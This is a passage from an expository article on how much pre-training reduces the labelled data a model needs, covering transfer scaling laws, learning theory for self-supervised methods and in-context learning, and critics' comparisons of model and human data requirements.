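so pre-training on English was worth about 140 million characters of Python, or some 475 times the Python that the model actually received. Hernandez and colleagues read a multiple of about 1,000 from their measured curves for the same case. The fit is therefore off by a factor of about two here, although it describes the overall pattern well across several orders of magnitude.

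Dividing $D_T$ by $D_F$ shows how the saving changes as data accumulates:

$$\frac{D_T}{D_F} = \frac{k\,N^{\beta}}{(D_F)^{1-\alpha}}$$

Since $1-\alpha$ is 0.82, using ten times as much Python divides the multiple by about 6.6. In the example, it falls from 475 at 300,000 characters to about 72 at 3 million. The amount transferred still grows, but much more slowly than the Python data. Larger models gain more from pre-training, since ten times as many parameters multiply $D_T$ by about 2.4.

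Pre-training on data closer to the task also helps when task data is scarce. When Hernandez and colleagues replaced half of the English text with code in other programming languages, $k$ rose to $2.1 \times 10^5$ and $\alpha$ fell to 0.096. For the same small model and 300,000 characters, the formula gives a multiple of about 1,800. However, the lower $\alpha$ means this advantage shrinks faster as Python data increases. Hernandez and colleagues had expected the other programming languages to help more.

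Hernandez and colleagues concluded that most of the benefit came from the English text itself rather than from any Python it contained. To test this, they added a known amount of Python to the pre-training data, equal to 0.3% of it. If existing traces of Python had explained the whole effect, this should have roughly doubled the effective data, but it increased it 4.5-fold.

The formula holds only when $D_F$ is at most a tenth of the data needed to bring the model within about 1% of its best possible loss. It also comes from a single pair of data types, and the Python examples had no human labels, so the multiples apply to labelled examples only by analogy. The formula has no term for the amount of pre-training data, so it doesn't show how many characters of English were needed to save each character of Python. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) addresses part of this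 gap by modelling the loss directly from the number of pre-training steps and the amount of fine-tuning data.

### When pre-training saves little or nothing

The gain from pre-training can shrink to almost nothing when a task has plenty of labels. Howard and Ruder trained on each full dataset with and without pre-training on Wikipedia. On TREC-6, which has 5,500 labelled questions, pre-training cut the error from 10.67% to 5.69%. On IMDb, with 25,000 reviews, it cut the error from 5.63% to 5.00%, and on AG, with 120,000 news items, only from 5.52% to 5.38%. Chen and colleagues saw no gain for a standard ResNet-50 with all of ImageNet's labels, which reached 76.3% accuracy after pre-training and fine-tuning and 76.6% when trained from scratch. Their larger networks still gained, the largest by 2.6 points. In speech recognition, pre-training on 53,200 hours of audio lowered the error rate on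 harder recordings from 4.6% to 3.3%, even with 960 hours of transcribed speech available.

Pre-training can even hurt performance. In the Python experiments, models with about a million parameters did better when trained from scratch than when pre-trained, once they had more than 100 million characters of Python to learn from. Small pre-trained models failed to catch up even with 10 or 100 times the data that should have brought them close to their best performance. Hernandez and colleagues call this "ossification", meaning that pre-training leaves the weights in a state that makes it hard for the model to adapt. They did not test whether better training settings would fix the problem, and they note that large models might behave differently.

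Longer pre-training can cause a related problem in image models. Siméoni and colleagues observed that when they trained models with more than 300 million parameters for a long time, the representations of individual image patches gradually got worse. This matters for tasks that depend on local detail, such as outlining objects. Training a model with 7 billion parameters was worthwhile only after they added a further training phase, called Gram anchoring, to repair the damage.

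A pre-trained model can also fail if developers adapt it badly. When Howard and Ruder trained only the last layer of their classifier, its error was 16.09% on TREC-6 and 8.38% on AG, worse than the 13.36% and 6.81% they got by training from scratch. Fine-tuning all the layers at once worked better, but the model tended to lose what it had learned in pre-training as it fitted the labelled examples. They got more stable results by adding layers to the training one at a time, starting with the last, and changing the earlier layers more slowly.

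Prompting works poorly on some tasks. In WiC, a SuperGLUE task, the model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 got 49.4% right with 32 examples, no better than guessing, and its developers could not fix this by rewording the prompt. They noticed a similar weakness on other tasks that involve comparing two sentences. Le Scao and Rush found that a prompt was worth minus 424 examples on WiC, meaning that their model needed fewer labels without one. BERT-Large, which is much smaller than GPT-3, reached 69.6% on WiC after fine-tuning on labelled examples.

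## Why unlabelled data can stand in for labels

A label helps a learner by ruling out wrong answers. Suppose a learner has to sort photographs into two kinds, and 1,024 sorting rules are still possible. In the worst case, each yes-or-no label rules out at most half of the remaining rules, so the learner needs at least ten labels to find the right one. If training on unlabelled photographs has already reduced the list to eight rules, three labels may be enough. This works only if the right rule is among the eight. Unlabelled photographs don't contain the answers to the task, so a theory of pre-training has to explain why training on them should shorten the list without removing the right rule.

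### How dimension sets the number of labels

Practical models choose among infinitely many rules, so theorists often measure the choice by its dimension, meaning the number of weights that the labels have to determine. A linear predictor has one weight for each feature of the input. Noise in the labels makes each weight slightly wrong, and these errors add up. With $d$ features, $n$ labels and label noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the error beyond that of the best possible predictor is roughly

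$$\varepsilon \approx \sigma^2\,\frac{d}{n}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n \approx \sigma^2\,\frac{d}{\varepsilon}$$

With $\sigma^2 = 1$ and a target error of 10%, the rule gives 10,000 / 0.1 = 100,000 labels for 10,000 raw features, such as the brightness of every pixel in a 100-by-100 photograph. If pre-training supplies ten good features instead, the rule gives 10 / 0.1 = 100 labels. These figures are only orders of magnitude, because the rule leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. The thousandfold reduction in labels equals the reduction in features, and it is the same for any target error.

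The ten features also have to keep the information the task needs. If a representation keeps a bird's colour but discards its shape, and two species differ only in shape, no number of labels will let a classifier tell them apart. Theorists call the resulting error approximation error, as opposed to estimation error, which comes from having too few labels. To show that pre-training helps, they have to show it produces a representation with few dimensions and a small approximation error.

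### Predicting one part of the data from another

Lee, Lei and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting What You Already Know Helps*, proved such a result for models that predict a hidden part of the input. One of their examples is a network that predicts the colours of landscape photographs, which later have to be sorted into deserts, forests and seas. Call the visible part of the input $X_1$, the hidden part $X_2$ and the later label $Y$. The simplest version of the theorem assumes that $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent once $Y$ is known. In other words, for someone who already knows that a photograph shows a desert, the greyscale picture gives no further help in guessing its colours. The best possible prediction of the colours is then

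$$\mathbb{E}[X_2 \mid X_1] = \sum_{y} P(Y=y \mid X_1)\;\mathbb{E}[X_2 \mid Y=y]$$

The predicted colour is a mixture of the average colours of deserts, forests and seas, weighted by how probable each label is given the greyscale picture. If the network predicts nine parts desert yellow to one part forest green, that corresponds to a 90% chance of desert and a 10% chance of forest. A linear layer can recover these probabilities, provided that no label's average colour is a mixture of the others'. The number of labelled examples needed grows in proportion to the number of possible labels, however complicated the relation between pixels and labels is.

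Real data rarely satisfies this assumption, as Lee and colleagues say themselves. Knowing that a picture shows a building is not enough to fill in a missing façade, because the rest of the picture also gives away the architectural style and the position of the windows. Their main theorem allows for such extra factors and for some remaining dependence:

$$\text{excess error} \;\lesssim\; \sigma^2\frac{d_2}{n} + \frac{\epsilon_{\text{CI}}^2}{\beta^2} + \frac{\epsilon_{\text{pre}}^2}{\beta^2}$$

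Here $d_2$ is the dimension of the hidden part and $n$ is the number of labels. $\epsilon_{\text{CI}}$ measures how much the two parts still depend on each other once the label and the extra factors are known, $\epsilon_{\text{pre}}$ is the error left over from pre-training, and $\beta$ reflects how strongly the hidden part is connected with the label. More labels shrink only the first term. The other two limit how low the error can go while the representation stays frozen, and Lee and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may be needed to reduce it further. Keeping only the most important directions of the representation replaces $d_2$ with $km$, where $m$ is the number of values the extra factors can take. Each additional factor needed to fill in the façade therefore raises the number of labels required.

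Text can fit the assumption better under a crude model such as a topic model, in which each document mixes $k$ topics and each word comes independently from one of them. With a representation that predicts the words in the second half of a document from those in the first, the number of labels needed is then proportional to $k$ rather than to the size of the vocabulary.

Lee and colleagues also tested the idea on American school yearbook portraits from 1905 to 2013, which hadn't been designed to satisfy the assumption. They hid the face, trained a network to fill it in from the surrounding hair, clothes and background, and then fitted a linear model to predict the year from the network's output. With small labelled sets, this worked better than a standard image network trained from scratch on the visible border. The result supports the general mechanism, but it doesn't show how close the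 portraits come to conditional independence.

### Contrastive learning and hidden classes

Contrastive learning needs a different argument. In *A Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Unsupervised Representation Learning* (2019), Arora, Khandeparkar and colleagues assume that the world contains hidden classes, such as "dog" or "tree". In their setup, both members of a similar pair come independently from the same class, and the contrasting example comes from a randomly chosen class. The model must later tell some of these same classes apart.

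The theorem concerns a very simple classifier. It averages the representations of each class and assigns a new input to the class whose average matches it best. Let $q$ be the chance that two randomly drawn classes are the same. For tasks with two classes, the average loss of this classifier satisfies

$$L_{\text{task}} \;\le\; \frac{L_{\text{con}} - q}{1-q} + \frac{\text{Gen}_M}{1-q}$$

where $L_{\text{con}}$ is the lowest contrastive loss that the chosen type of network can reach, and $\text{Gen}_M$ is a penalty for having only $M$ unlabelled training examples, which shrinks to zero as $M$ grows. The proof rests on a simple observation. Contrastive training in effect classifies each input by comparing it with one random member of each class, and an average of many members is at least as good a guide as a single one. A network that does well on the harder comparison must therefore do well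 on the easier one.

Only the class averages now depend on labels, and a few examples can be enough to estimate them. Arora and colleagues built a dataset in which each of 3,029 Wikipedia articles was a class and its sentences were the examples. On two-way tasks, their classifier was 97.7% accurate with averages from all the labelled sentences and 96.9% accurate with averages from five per class. But they made the similar pairs by drawing two examples from the same class, so the assumption was certain to hold. The guarantee also covers only average performance across small tasks. When the model had to choose among all 100 categories of CIFAR-100, an image dataset, averages from five labels per category gave 25.0% accuracy, compared with 67.3% with a representation trained on labels.

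The theorem also explains a weakness of the method. When the contrasting example comes from the same class as the pair, training pushes apart examples that belong together. This happens 1% of the time with 100 equally common classes and half the time with two. Using more contrasting examples makes such collisions more frequent, and in the experiments, adding more stopped helping after a point. In a worst case constructed by Arora and colleagues, one representation separates two classes perfectly but also has large irrelevant components, while another maps every input to zero and is therefore useless. Training selects the useless one because it has the lower contrastive loss.

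Later results have relaxed the assumptions. SimCLR's two views of a photograph are not independent draws from a class. *Theoretical Foundations of Representation Learning using Unlabeled Data* (2025) presents a bound that links SimCLR's loss to the error of a linear classifier trained afterwards, without requiring independence. The bound still assumes that paired views tend to belong to the same class.

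### Why predicting the next word helps with classification

Saunshi, Malladi and Arora (2020) observe in *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* that many classification tasks can be recast as sentence completion, which helps explain why a model that predicts the next word can also sort film reviews. After a favourable review, a smiling emoticon is more likely to come next than a frowning one. Adding "This movie is" to the end of the review makes the signal clearer, because adjectives such as "good" and "boring" then become likely next words. A classifier can use a weighted sum of the predicted word probabilities, with positive weights for words like "good" and negative weights for words like "boring".

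They call a task "natural" if a classifier of this kind, given the true next-word probabilities, has a loss of at most $\tau$ with no weight larger than $b$. A real model only approximates the true probabilities. If its prediction loss exceeds that of an ideal predictor by $\epsilon$, the loss on the task is at most

$$\tau + \sqrt{\frac{2b^2\epsilon}{\gamma}}$$

where $\gamma$ describes how well the pre-training text covers the task. If film reviews make up a thousandth of that text, $\gamma$ can be as low as 0.001, because in the worst case all of the model's errors fall on film reviews.

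The formula gives the right direction, but its bound is too loose to explain how well language models do. Hoffmann and colleagues' original scaling-law fit puts Chinchilla's loss about 0.25 above that of an ideal predictor. The second term is then 0.7 even with $\gamma = 1$ and $b = 1$. That is a poor score on the hinge loss, a common measure of classification loss, because a classifier that always outputs zero scores 1. Setting $b = 1$ is also generous, since the telling words would have to take up nearly all the probability. With $\gamma = 0.001$, the term exceeds 20 and the bound is useless. Saunshi and colleagues derive a tighter version for models whose errors are spread more evenly over the text.

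Their experiments are better evidence for the completion idea. They froze a small GPT-2 model and trained linear classifiers on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of film-review sentences. A classifier given only the probabilities of at most 30 relevant words was right 82.6% of the time, and 85.4% with a prompt added. One that used all 768 numbers in the model's representation reached 87.5% without a prompt, and fine-tuning the whole model reached 91.4%. By the dimension rule above, reaching 10% error takes about 300 labels with 30 features and nearly 8,000 with 768, although people also helped the smaller classifier by choosing its words.

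The theorem shows that a good linear classifier exists, but not how many labelled examples are needed to find one. It also covers only classification with frozen features, and the features it applies to perform somewhat worse than the ones practitioners use.

### Fine-tuning with about 200 parameters

Fine-tuning looks like a counterexample to all of this. It adjusts hundreds of millions of weights, so the dimension rule would seem to require hundreds of millions of labels, yet a few thousand often suffice. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested whether the task really requires so many independent adjustments. They froze the pre-trained weights $\theta_0$ and trained only a short list of $d$ numbers, $\theta_d$. A fixed random projection $P$ spread these numbers over all the weights of the model:

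$$\theta = \theta_0 + P(\theta_d)$$

They then looked for the smallest $d$ that reached 90% of the score of ordinary fine-tuning, and called it the intrinsic dimension of the task for that model. For RoBERTa-Large, it was 207 on MRPC, a set of about 3,700 sentence pairs in which the model has to recognise paraphrases, and 774 on QQP, a similar task with 363,000 pairs of questions. The much smaller BERT-Base needed 1,608 and 8,030. Since the directions were random, choosing them better would probably lower $d$ further.

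The 90% threshold is lenient. If full fine-tuning scores 85% on a two-way task, the threshold is 76.5%, which requires only about three quarters of the improvement over random guessing. Still, an adjustment that fits in less than a kilobyte achieves most of the improvement. This may explain why few examples are enough, since the labels are only needed to select a small change to a model that can already nearly do the task.

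To test whether pre-training lowers intrinsic dimension, Aghajanyan and colleagues trained a RoBERTa-Base model from scratch and measured the intrinsic dimension of six tasks every 10,000 updates. The dimension fell steadily, even though the model never saw the tasks during pre-training, and was lower for easy tasks than for hard ones. Among published models, larger ones also tended to have lower intrinsic dimensions, which fits the results in image recognition and code, where larger models gained more from pre-training.

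They also proved that the gap between the error on the training examples and the error on new ones is at most of the order of $\sqrt{d/n}$. For MRPC, with $d = 207$ and $n = 3700$, this is about 0.24. If $d$ were in the hundreds of millions, it would be in the hundreds, which is too large to be informative. However, the proof applies only to models trained through the random projection, and nobody had shown that ordinary fine-tuning stays within so small a space. The proof also treats the pre-trained weights as given. The 207 numbers describe the task only to someone who already has RoBERTa-Large, so the bound leaves out whatever was needed to train that model.

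In *Provable Target Sample Complexity Improvements as Pre-Trained Models Scale*, Fukuchi, Hataya and Matsui (2026) proved that better pre-trained models reduce the number of examples needed for the later task, for methods that train a small number of added or selected weights, such as adapters. Earlier theory could not explain this reduction.

### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

When a model learns from examples in a prompt, its weights don't change, so the labels must narrow the choice in some other way. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, propose that the model infers which kind of document it is reading. In their example, the prompt states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, and ends with "Marie Curie was". Biographies often give a name and then a nationality, so a model that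 has learned to continue biographies can recognise the pattern and continue with "Polish".

They call the underlying pattern a concept. A model that fits its pre-training data perfectly would predict

$$p(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) = \int p(\text{output} \mid \text{concept}, \text{prompt})\; p(\text{concept} \mid \text{prompt})\; d(\text{concept})$$

which averages the predictions of all concepts, weighted by how probable each is given the prompt. Suppose that the odds are initially 100 to 1 against the name-and-nationality pattern, and that each example is four times as likely under this pattern as under the alternatives. After three examples the odds are still slightly against it (64 to 100). After four they favour it by 256 to 100, and after six by about 41 to 1. A handful of examples can be enough because pre-training has already supplied both the concepts and the probabilities.

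A prompt is an odd document, though. Real biographies don't jump from one person's nationality to another person's name, so the joins between examples mislead the model a little. Xie and colleagues analysed the problem for artificial text from hidden Markov models, which move between unseen states according to fixed probabilities and produce a token at each step. In this setting, a concept is a set of transition probabilities. In-context learning reaches the best possible accuracy as the number of examples grows if, for every wrong concept $\theta$,

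$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \text{KL}_j(\theta^{*} \,\|\, \theta) \;>\; \epsilon_{\text{start}} + \epsilon_{\text{delim}}$$

The left side adds up, over the $k$ tokens of an example, how differently the right concept $\theta^*$ and the wrong one predict the next token. The right side is the confusion caused by the start of each example and the separator before it. Longer examples help because their inputs also carry evidence about the concept. If some wrong concepts are too similar to the right one for the condition to hold, some error remains, but under further assumptions it still falls as examples get longer.

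Xie and colleagues checked this by training small models on about 10 million tokens generated from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples in the prompt, but not when they trained a model on a single concept or on random transitions between tokens. In-context learning also failed for five concepts that were absent from the training data. The theorem does not cover that case, because it assumes that the right concept was seen in pre-training.

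Later work has both extended and challenged the Bayesian account. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, describes a bound of $\log(N)/t$ on the in-context error for a mixture of $N$ possible sources and a prompt of length $t$. The same logarithm appears in the halving argument, where 1,024 rules required ten labels. The survey also reports that transformers behaved like a Bayesian predictor on kinds of function that were absent from pre-training, which suggests that the failure on new concepts may not be general. However, *AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence that large language models violate the martingale property, which requires a learner's present prediction to equal the average of the predictions it would make after seeing one more example. A Bayesian learner has this property whenever the order of the examples carries no information, so real models may follow Bayes' rule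 only approximately, or not at all.

### What the loss leaves out

All these theorems connect success in pre-training with success on a later task. *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases* (Saunshi, Ash and colleagues, 2022) shows that a representation can succeed in pre-training and still be useless for the later task. In the paper's simplest example, an input is a list of numbers, each 1 or −1, and only the first few determine the label. The altered views used for contrastive training keep those few unchanged and shrink the rest by a random factor, so only irrelevant information changes, as one would want. The table gives the contrastive loss and the later accuracy of several representations.

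| Representation | Contrastive loss | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect, constructed by hand | 4.939 | 100 |
| Spurious, constructed by hand | 4.939 | 50 |
| Two-layer network | 5.039 | 74.1 |
| Two-layer network with weight decay | 5.040 | 89.5 |
| Linear | 5.134 | 99.5 |

Two representations have the same, lowest possible loss, but one gives perfect accuracy and the other is no better than guessing. Among the trained representations, the linear one has the worst loss and the best accuracy. This happens because altering an input shrinks its numbers without changing their signs, so the original input can be worked out from an altered view. The objective then only requires the network to tell individual inputs apart, and a representation that shuffles their identities does this just as well. A linear network can't do this shuffling, and this limitation, which theorists call an inductive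 bias, rules out the bad solutions that the objective allows.

Saunshi and colleagues proved that when views of different inputs never overlap, any bound that depends on the loss but ignores the type of network can guarantee accuracy hardly better than guessing. They also found that ordinary image training comes close to this situation. They trained a network to identify which of 5,000 pictures of the same category an altered view came from, and it was right more than 99.5% of the time. Yet contrastive learning works well on these images, so the amount of overlap between views can't be the whole explanation.

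In another test, researchers added a few random-looking pixels that made every image identifiable. Two architectures, the vision transformer and the MLP-Mixer, then reached a much lower contrastive loss than a ResNet, but their later accuracy was close to guessing. The ResNet, a convolutional network, did not use the added pixels and performed as well as before. The pixels were an artificial shortcut, and with the standard SimCLR alterations all three architectures behaved alike. But they also differed when the alterations were weaker, such as when random cropping was left out.

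Theoretical guarantees have since been extended to account for the network's architecture. *A Theoretical Study of Inductive Biases in Contrastive Learning* (HaoChen and Ma, 2022) showed that a network of limited capacity recovers the groupings in the data that suit its architecture and ignores many others. This can explain why a representation works even when it has far fewer dimensions than the data has clusters. *The Loss Is Not Enough* (2026) finds that when the training data fails a diversity condition, contrastive learning cannot recover the underlying structure without architectural constraints, however much data is used. The saving in labels therefore depends partly on the choice of network, and more unlabelled data cannot always substitute for that choice.

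### How much unlabelled data the theorems require

Most of these results bound the number of labels needed but give little information about the number of unlabelled examples. Lee and colleagues' simplest theorem assumes perfect pre-training because unlabelled data is cheap. Their main theorem uses $\epsilon_{\text{pre}}$ to represent the effect of imperfect pre-training, but doesn't show how much data would make it small. The theorem on next-word prediction treats $\epsilon$ the same way. Combining that theorem with Hoffmann and colleagues' original fit gives a rough estimate of how much text is needed. Halving the square-root term means cutting $\epsilon$ to a quarter, which would take about 140 times as much text if model size were no obstacle. The theorem gives only an upper limit, so the real error may fall faster.

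Arora and colleagues do account for the unlabelled sample, through the penalty $\text{Gen}_M$. How fast this penalty shrinks depends on the network's complexity, which they relate to the complexity that determines how many labels training from scratch would need. In their framework, the difficult part of the learning still requires data, but that data can be unlabelled. For large modern networks, general complexity measures like this are usually far too pessimistic to give a useful number.

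*Fast Rates for Semi-Supervised Learning via Data-Augmentation Graph Regularization* (2026) notes that theory about which features self-supervised methods learn assumes unlimited unlabelled data and does not cover finite sets of labels. The paper adds a bound for finite sets of labels, which improves on the usual supervised rate of $1/\sqrt{n}$ when the altered views are well chosen.

Tinati and Tu (2026), in *On the Asymptotics of Self-Supervised Pre-training*, count both kinds of data. They consider $m$ unlabelled and $n$ labelled examples and let both grow while the ratio $m/n$ stays fixed. The error above the unavoidable noise then behaves like

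$$\text{excess error} \;\approx\; \frac{a}{n} + \frac{c}{m}$$

where $a$ depends on the dimension of the ideal representation and $c$ on how errors in pre-training carry over to the task. Labels reduce the first term and unlabelled examples the second. Once $m$ is large, more pre-training data hardly helps, because the shortage of labels dominates. In the other direction, there is a threshold for $m/n$ below which pre-training does worse than using the labels alone.

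In the earlier example, with noise of variance 1, the ten good features give $a = 10$, while training directly on the 10,000 raw features gives an error of about $10{,}000/n$. If $c$ is one million, pre-training gives a lower error than direct training only when there are more than about 100 unlabelled examples per label. With 100 labels, the error after pre-training is 0.2 with 10 million unlabelled examples, 0.11 with 100 million and 0.101 with a billion.

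The value of $c$ here is invented, and the result depends on it. Tinati and Tu calculate it for simple statistical models, such as mixtures of bell-shaped distributions, and get substantially sharper results than earlier bounds. They assume independent samples, a linear predictor on top of the representation, and a representation that can express the right answer exactly. Web text and large language models are far from meeting these conditions, so we can't use the formula to calculate how many tokens a language model needs.

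## The criticism that the need for data was moved, not removed

Most of the theorems above assume unlabelled data is plentiful and count only the labels. Critics of pre-training count the unlabelled data too, and compare the total with what a person needs. Cognitive scientists were already making this complaint in 2016, before today's language models, about networks that learned each task from scratch.

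### One handwritten letter and two hours of Frostbite

Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) illustrated the complaint with handwriting and a video game in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 6,000 training images of each digit. The best networks trained on it misread only 0.2% of the test images, which is close to human performance. But a person can learn to recognise an unfamiliar character from a single example, and can then draw new versions of it and break it into strokes.

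The video game was Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes. DQN, a network that learned Atari games from the screen and the score, practised for about 924 hours of game time and scored less than 10% as much as a professional gamer who had practised for about two hours. Later versions reached 83% and 96% of the gamer's score, but after two hours of practice the first of these was still below 3.5%, compared with about 1.5% for random play. Two of the paper's authors watched two minutes of expert play on YouTube and matched or beat the gamer's average after at most 20 minutes of practice.

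People could also change goals immediately. Someone who knows Frostbite can try to get the lowest possible score, or to beat a friend by only a little, whereas DQN would have needed retraining.

A reviewer objected that the comparison was unfair, because the gamer had years of related experience and DQN had none. Lake and colleagues agreed and replied that this was their point. People "never start completely from scratch", so a machine meant to learn like them also needs prior knowledge, such as how objects move and what other people want. They left open whether developers should build this knowledge in or let networks learn it from related tasks. Pre-training on web data is one way of learning it, and GPT-3 could pick up many tasks from 32 examples or fewer. Critics have since focused on how much data it takes to learn that prior knowledge.

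### Buying skill with data

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argued that a high level of skill is no sign of intelligence if developers can buy it with data. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, given its priors, its experience and how hard it is to generalise from that experience to new situations. For one task and one level of skill, the core of his measure is a ratio:

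$$\text{efficiency} \;\propto\; \frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

His example of skill gained by adding data is a lookup table that stores game situations with a good action for each. For a new situation, it uses the action stored for the most similar one. With enough stored situations, such a table could master any video game, since developers can generate unlimited game data. But more data would never make it better at generalising, because that depends only on its rule for judging similarity.

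Chollet thought the deep learning systems of 2019 were much like this table. OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top players. Within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, people well below champion level found reliable ways to beat it.

Pre-training data lowers a model's efficiency on this measure, whether it counts as experience (when the measurement covers all of training) or as priors (when the measurement starts with the finished model). Needing only five examples in a prompt is therefore not enough for a high score. The same rule applies to people, whose innate knowledge counts as priors.

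Chollet does not present this as the only correct definition of intelligence. He accepts that skill alone is the right measure when developers know in advance exactly what a system has to do. His argument matters most for systems that have to handle tasks their developers did not foresee.

### How large the gap is

Michael Frank, a psychologist at Stanford, estimates in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) that children are exposed to at most about a million words of speech a month. Children who hear little language get about a tenth of that. Reading two or three books a week adds roughly ten million words a year. The table compares his estimates with the 1.4 trillion tokens used to train Chinchilla.

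| Person | Words met | Chinchilla's tokens per word |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year-old, little language | 6 million | about 230,000 |
| Five-year-old, much language | 60 million | about 23,000 |
| Twenty-year-old, little language, no reading | 30 million | about 47,000 |
| Twenty-year-old, much language and reading | 400 million | 3,500 |

Frank describes the gap as four or five orders of magnitude for children, and at least three even for the most literate adults. The range matters because children at the lower end can still learn the rules of a new board game at school. Tokens are somewhat shorter than words, so the table's ratios are slightly too high for Chinchilla, but leading models now train on at least ten times as much text.

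Frank offers three explanations, which could all be true. Evolution may have given infants some knowledge of objects and agents, or brains structured to acquire it quickly. Children also see, hear and touch the things that words refer to. And much of the language they hear comes from conversations they take part in, often with adults who simplify their speech. None of these explanations requires the brain to have a better general learning method, since they amount to a better starting point, more data and better data, respectively.

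Part of the gap may also come from unequal tests, since researchers often give language models complex reasoning problems and children simple tasks with a lot of support. Frank expects a gap to remain under fairer tests, because adults pass most of the tests designed for language models despite having encountered far less language than the models.

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, made a more recent estimate in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (Patel, 2026). He assumes that a person hears and reads 2,000 words an hour, which gives about 200 million by adulthood. That is 100,000 hours of language, or some 15 hours a day for 18 years. He puts the training data of leading models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. For 10 trillion and 100 trillion, the ratios are

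$$\frac{10^{13}}{2\times10^{8}} = 50{,}000 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{10^{14}}{2\times10^{8}} = 500{,}000$$

Patel calls the difference "close to a million fold", which would require training on 200 trillion tokens. His figure fits better for people exposed to little language. Using Frank's lower bound of 30 million words by age 20, the same two models would have been trained on about 330,000 and 3.3 million times as much language as a person receives. Patel also rejects evolution, the senses and brain size as explanations for so large a gap.

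Patel makes similar comparisons for physical skills. A teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Even if the teenager's first 16 years all count as training, he estimates that Waymo and Tesla have needed 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data for their self-driving cars. Sixteen years contain nearly 90,000 waking hours, so the estimate implies roughly 90 million to 900 million hours of driving data. Patel doesn't show how he arrived at it.

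Patel observes that a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot by remote control within hours, while millions of hours of recorded demonstrations have not been enough for robots to do complex, open-ended work by themselves. This suggests that current robot hardware could do much more with a better controller. But the human operator also has decades of experience with objects, and Patel takes such prior experience into account for driving but not for robotics.

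### Hundreds of experts for each added skill

Patel's other main argument is that a pre-trained model needs more teaching than an educated adult does to learn a new skill. An adult can learn another programming language without a hundred different professors, but AI companies need at least hundreds of experts for each skill they add. If pre-training only made up for what people get from evolution and childhood, he argues, a pre-trained model should be able to learn new skills with as little teaching as an educated adult.

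Companies pay experts to demonstrate solutions, explain their reasoning and write grading criteria, partly because reinforcement learning works only if the model sometimes succeeds. In this method, the model attempts a task many times, a checker picks out the successful attempts, and training makes the model more likely to produce similar answers. Patel describes this as a way of turning computing power into synthetic data. A model that solves a task once in 1,000 attempts will produce some successes to reward, but one that would succeed once in a billion attempts almost never will.

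Patel points to job advertisements from Mercor and Surge, two companies that supply such data. The advertisements are for specialists to turn old documents into polished Word files and lawyers to write realistic securities filings. The model also practises far more than a student, who might do a textbook problem once or twice. A common training method has the model generate hundreds to thousands of attempts at each task.

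This argument goes further than comparing word counts, because it challenges the saving in task examples that defenders of pre-training count as its main success. The results for text classification and speech recognition don't directly contradict it. Those systems learned narrow tasks, often from data similar to their pre-training data, whereas the companies want systems that meet professional standards across whole occupations.

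However, the advertisements show how much data companies buy, which may be more than they need. A company that earns billions from a slightly better model might hire 100 experts even if ten would have produced nearly the same result. Researchers have to vary the number of examples and measure the model's performance to find out how many it needs for a new skill.

Patel infers from this that recent progress has come mainly from wider and better data, and he doubts that models have become much more sample-efficient in training. As further evidence, he cites a finding by the research group Epoch AI that open models trail the best closed ones by only four months. Competitors can train on a leading model's answers, but they can't copy its training tricks or architectural details that way. He argues that if those drove progress, catching up should be harder. This is weak evidence at best, since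 methods also spread when researchers publish papers or change employers.

### Sutskever on generalisation

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, made a related criticism in Patel's November 2025 interview with him, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called this "very fundamental". He was puzzled that models did so well on hard tests but still made odd mistakes in ordinary use. For example, a model asked to fix a bug might introduce a second one, then bring back the first when asked to fix the second.

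To explain this, Sutskever compared two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. He and Patel expected the second student to have the better career. Sutskever thought models resemble the first student, only more so, because companies train them on every competition problem they can find and then create more. On this view, large amounts of data can hide poor generalisation, because a test score doesn't show how much practice went into it.

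He also considered whether evolution might explain why people learn from so little data. He thought it might for vision, hearing and movement, since our ancestors needed these for millions of years. But people also learn mathematics and programming well, and these are too recent for evolution to have prepared us. He concluded that people "might have just better machine learning, period".

This inference assumes that new skills don't rely much on old ones. Chollet, drawing on developmental psychology, lists small numbers, simple arithmetic and basic geometry among the things people may understand from birth. A student of mathematics could be building on these, so part of the advantage could still come from evolution. Sutskever offered no experiment to separate the two explanations. He said he had views on the missing principle but could not discuss them freely, and he acknowledged that neurons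 might do more computation than researchers assume.

### Three claims that critics run together

These critics make one or more of three claims: that pre-training uses a large amount of data in total, that the learning algorithm is worse than the brain's, and that this weakness limits what AI systems can do. Evidence for one is often presented as evidence for all three.

All of these critics hold that current systems use far more data than people do, and few defenders of pre-training would disagree. Frank mainly documents this gap and leaves its cause open.

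A large gap may reflect a difference in prior knowledge rather than a worse algorithm. In the earlier example of a linear predictor, good features cut the number of labels needed a thousandfold with no change to the algorithm. Someone who saw only the number of labels might credit a better algorithm instead of the features. Comparing the algorithms would require giving both learners the same prior knowledge and the same data.

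Patel and Sutskever nevertheless think the brain's algorithm is better. Patel believes people are on "a different scaling curve altogether", while Sutskever is slightly more cautious. Lake and colleagues want machines to learn by building models of causes, as they think people do, but they also attribute much of the speed of human learning to prior knowledge. Chollet argued that the deep learning of his time generalised poorly, though he allowed that later versions might do better.

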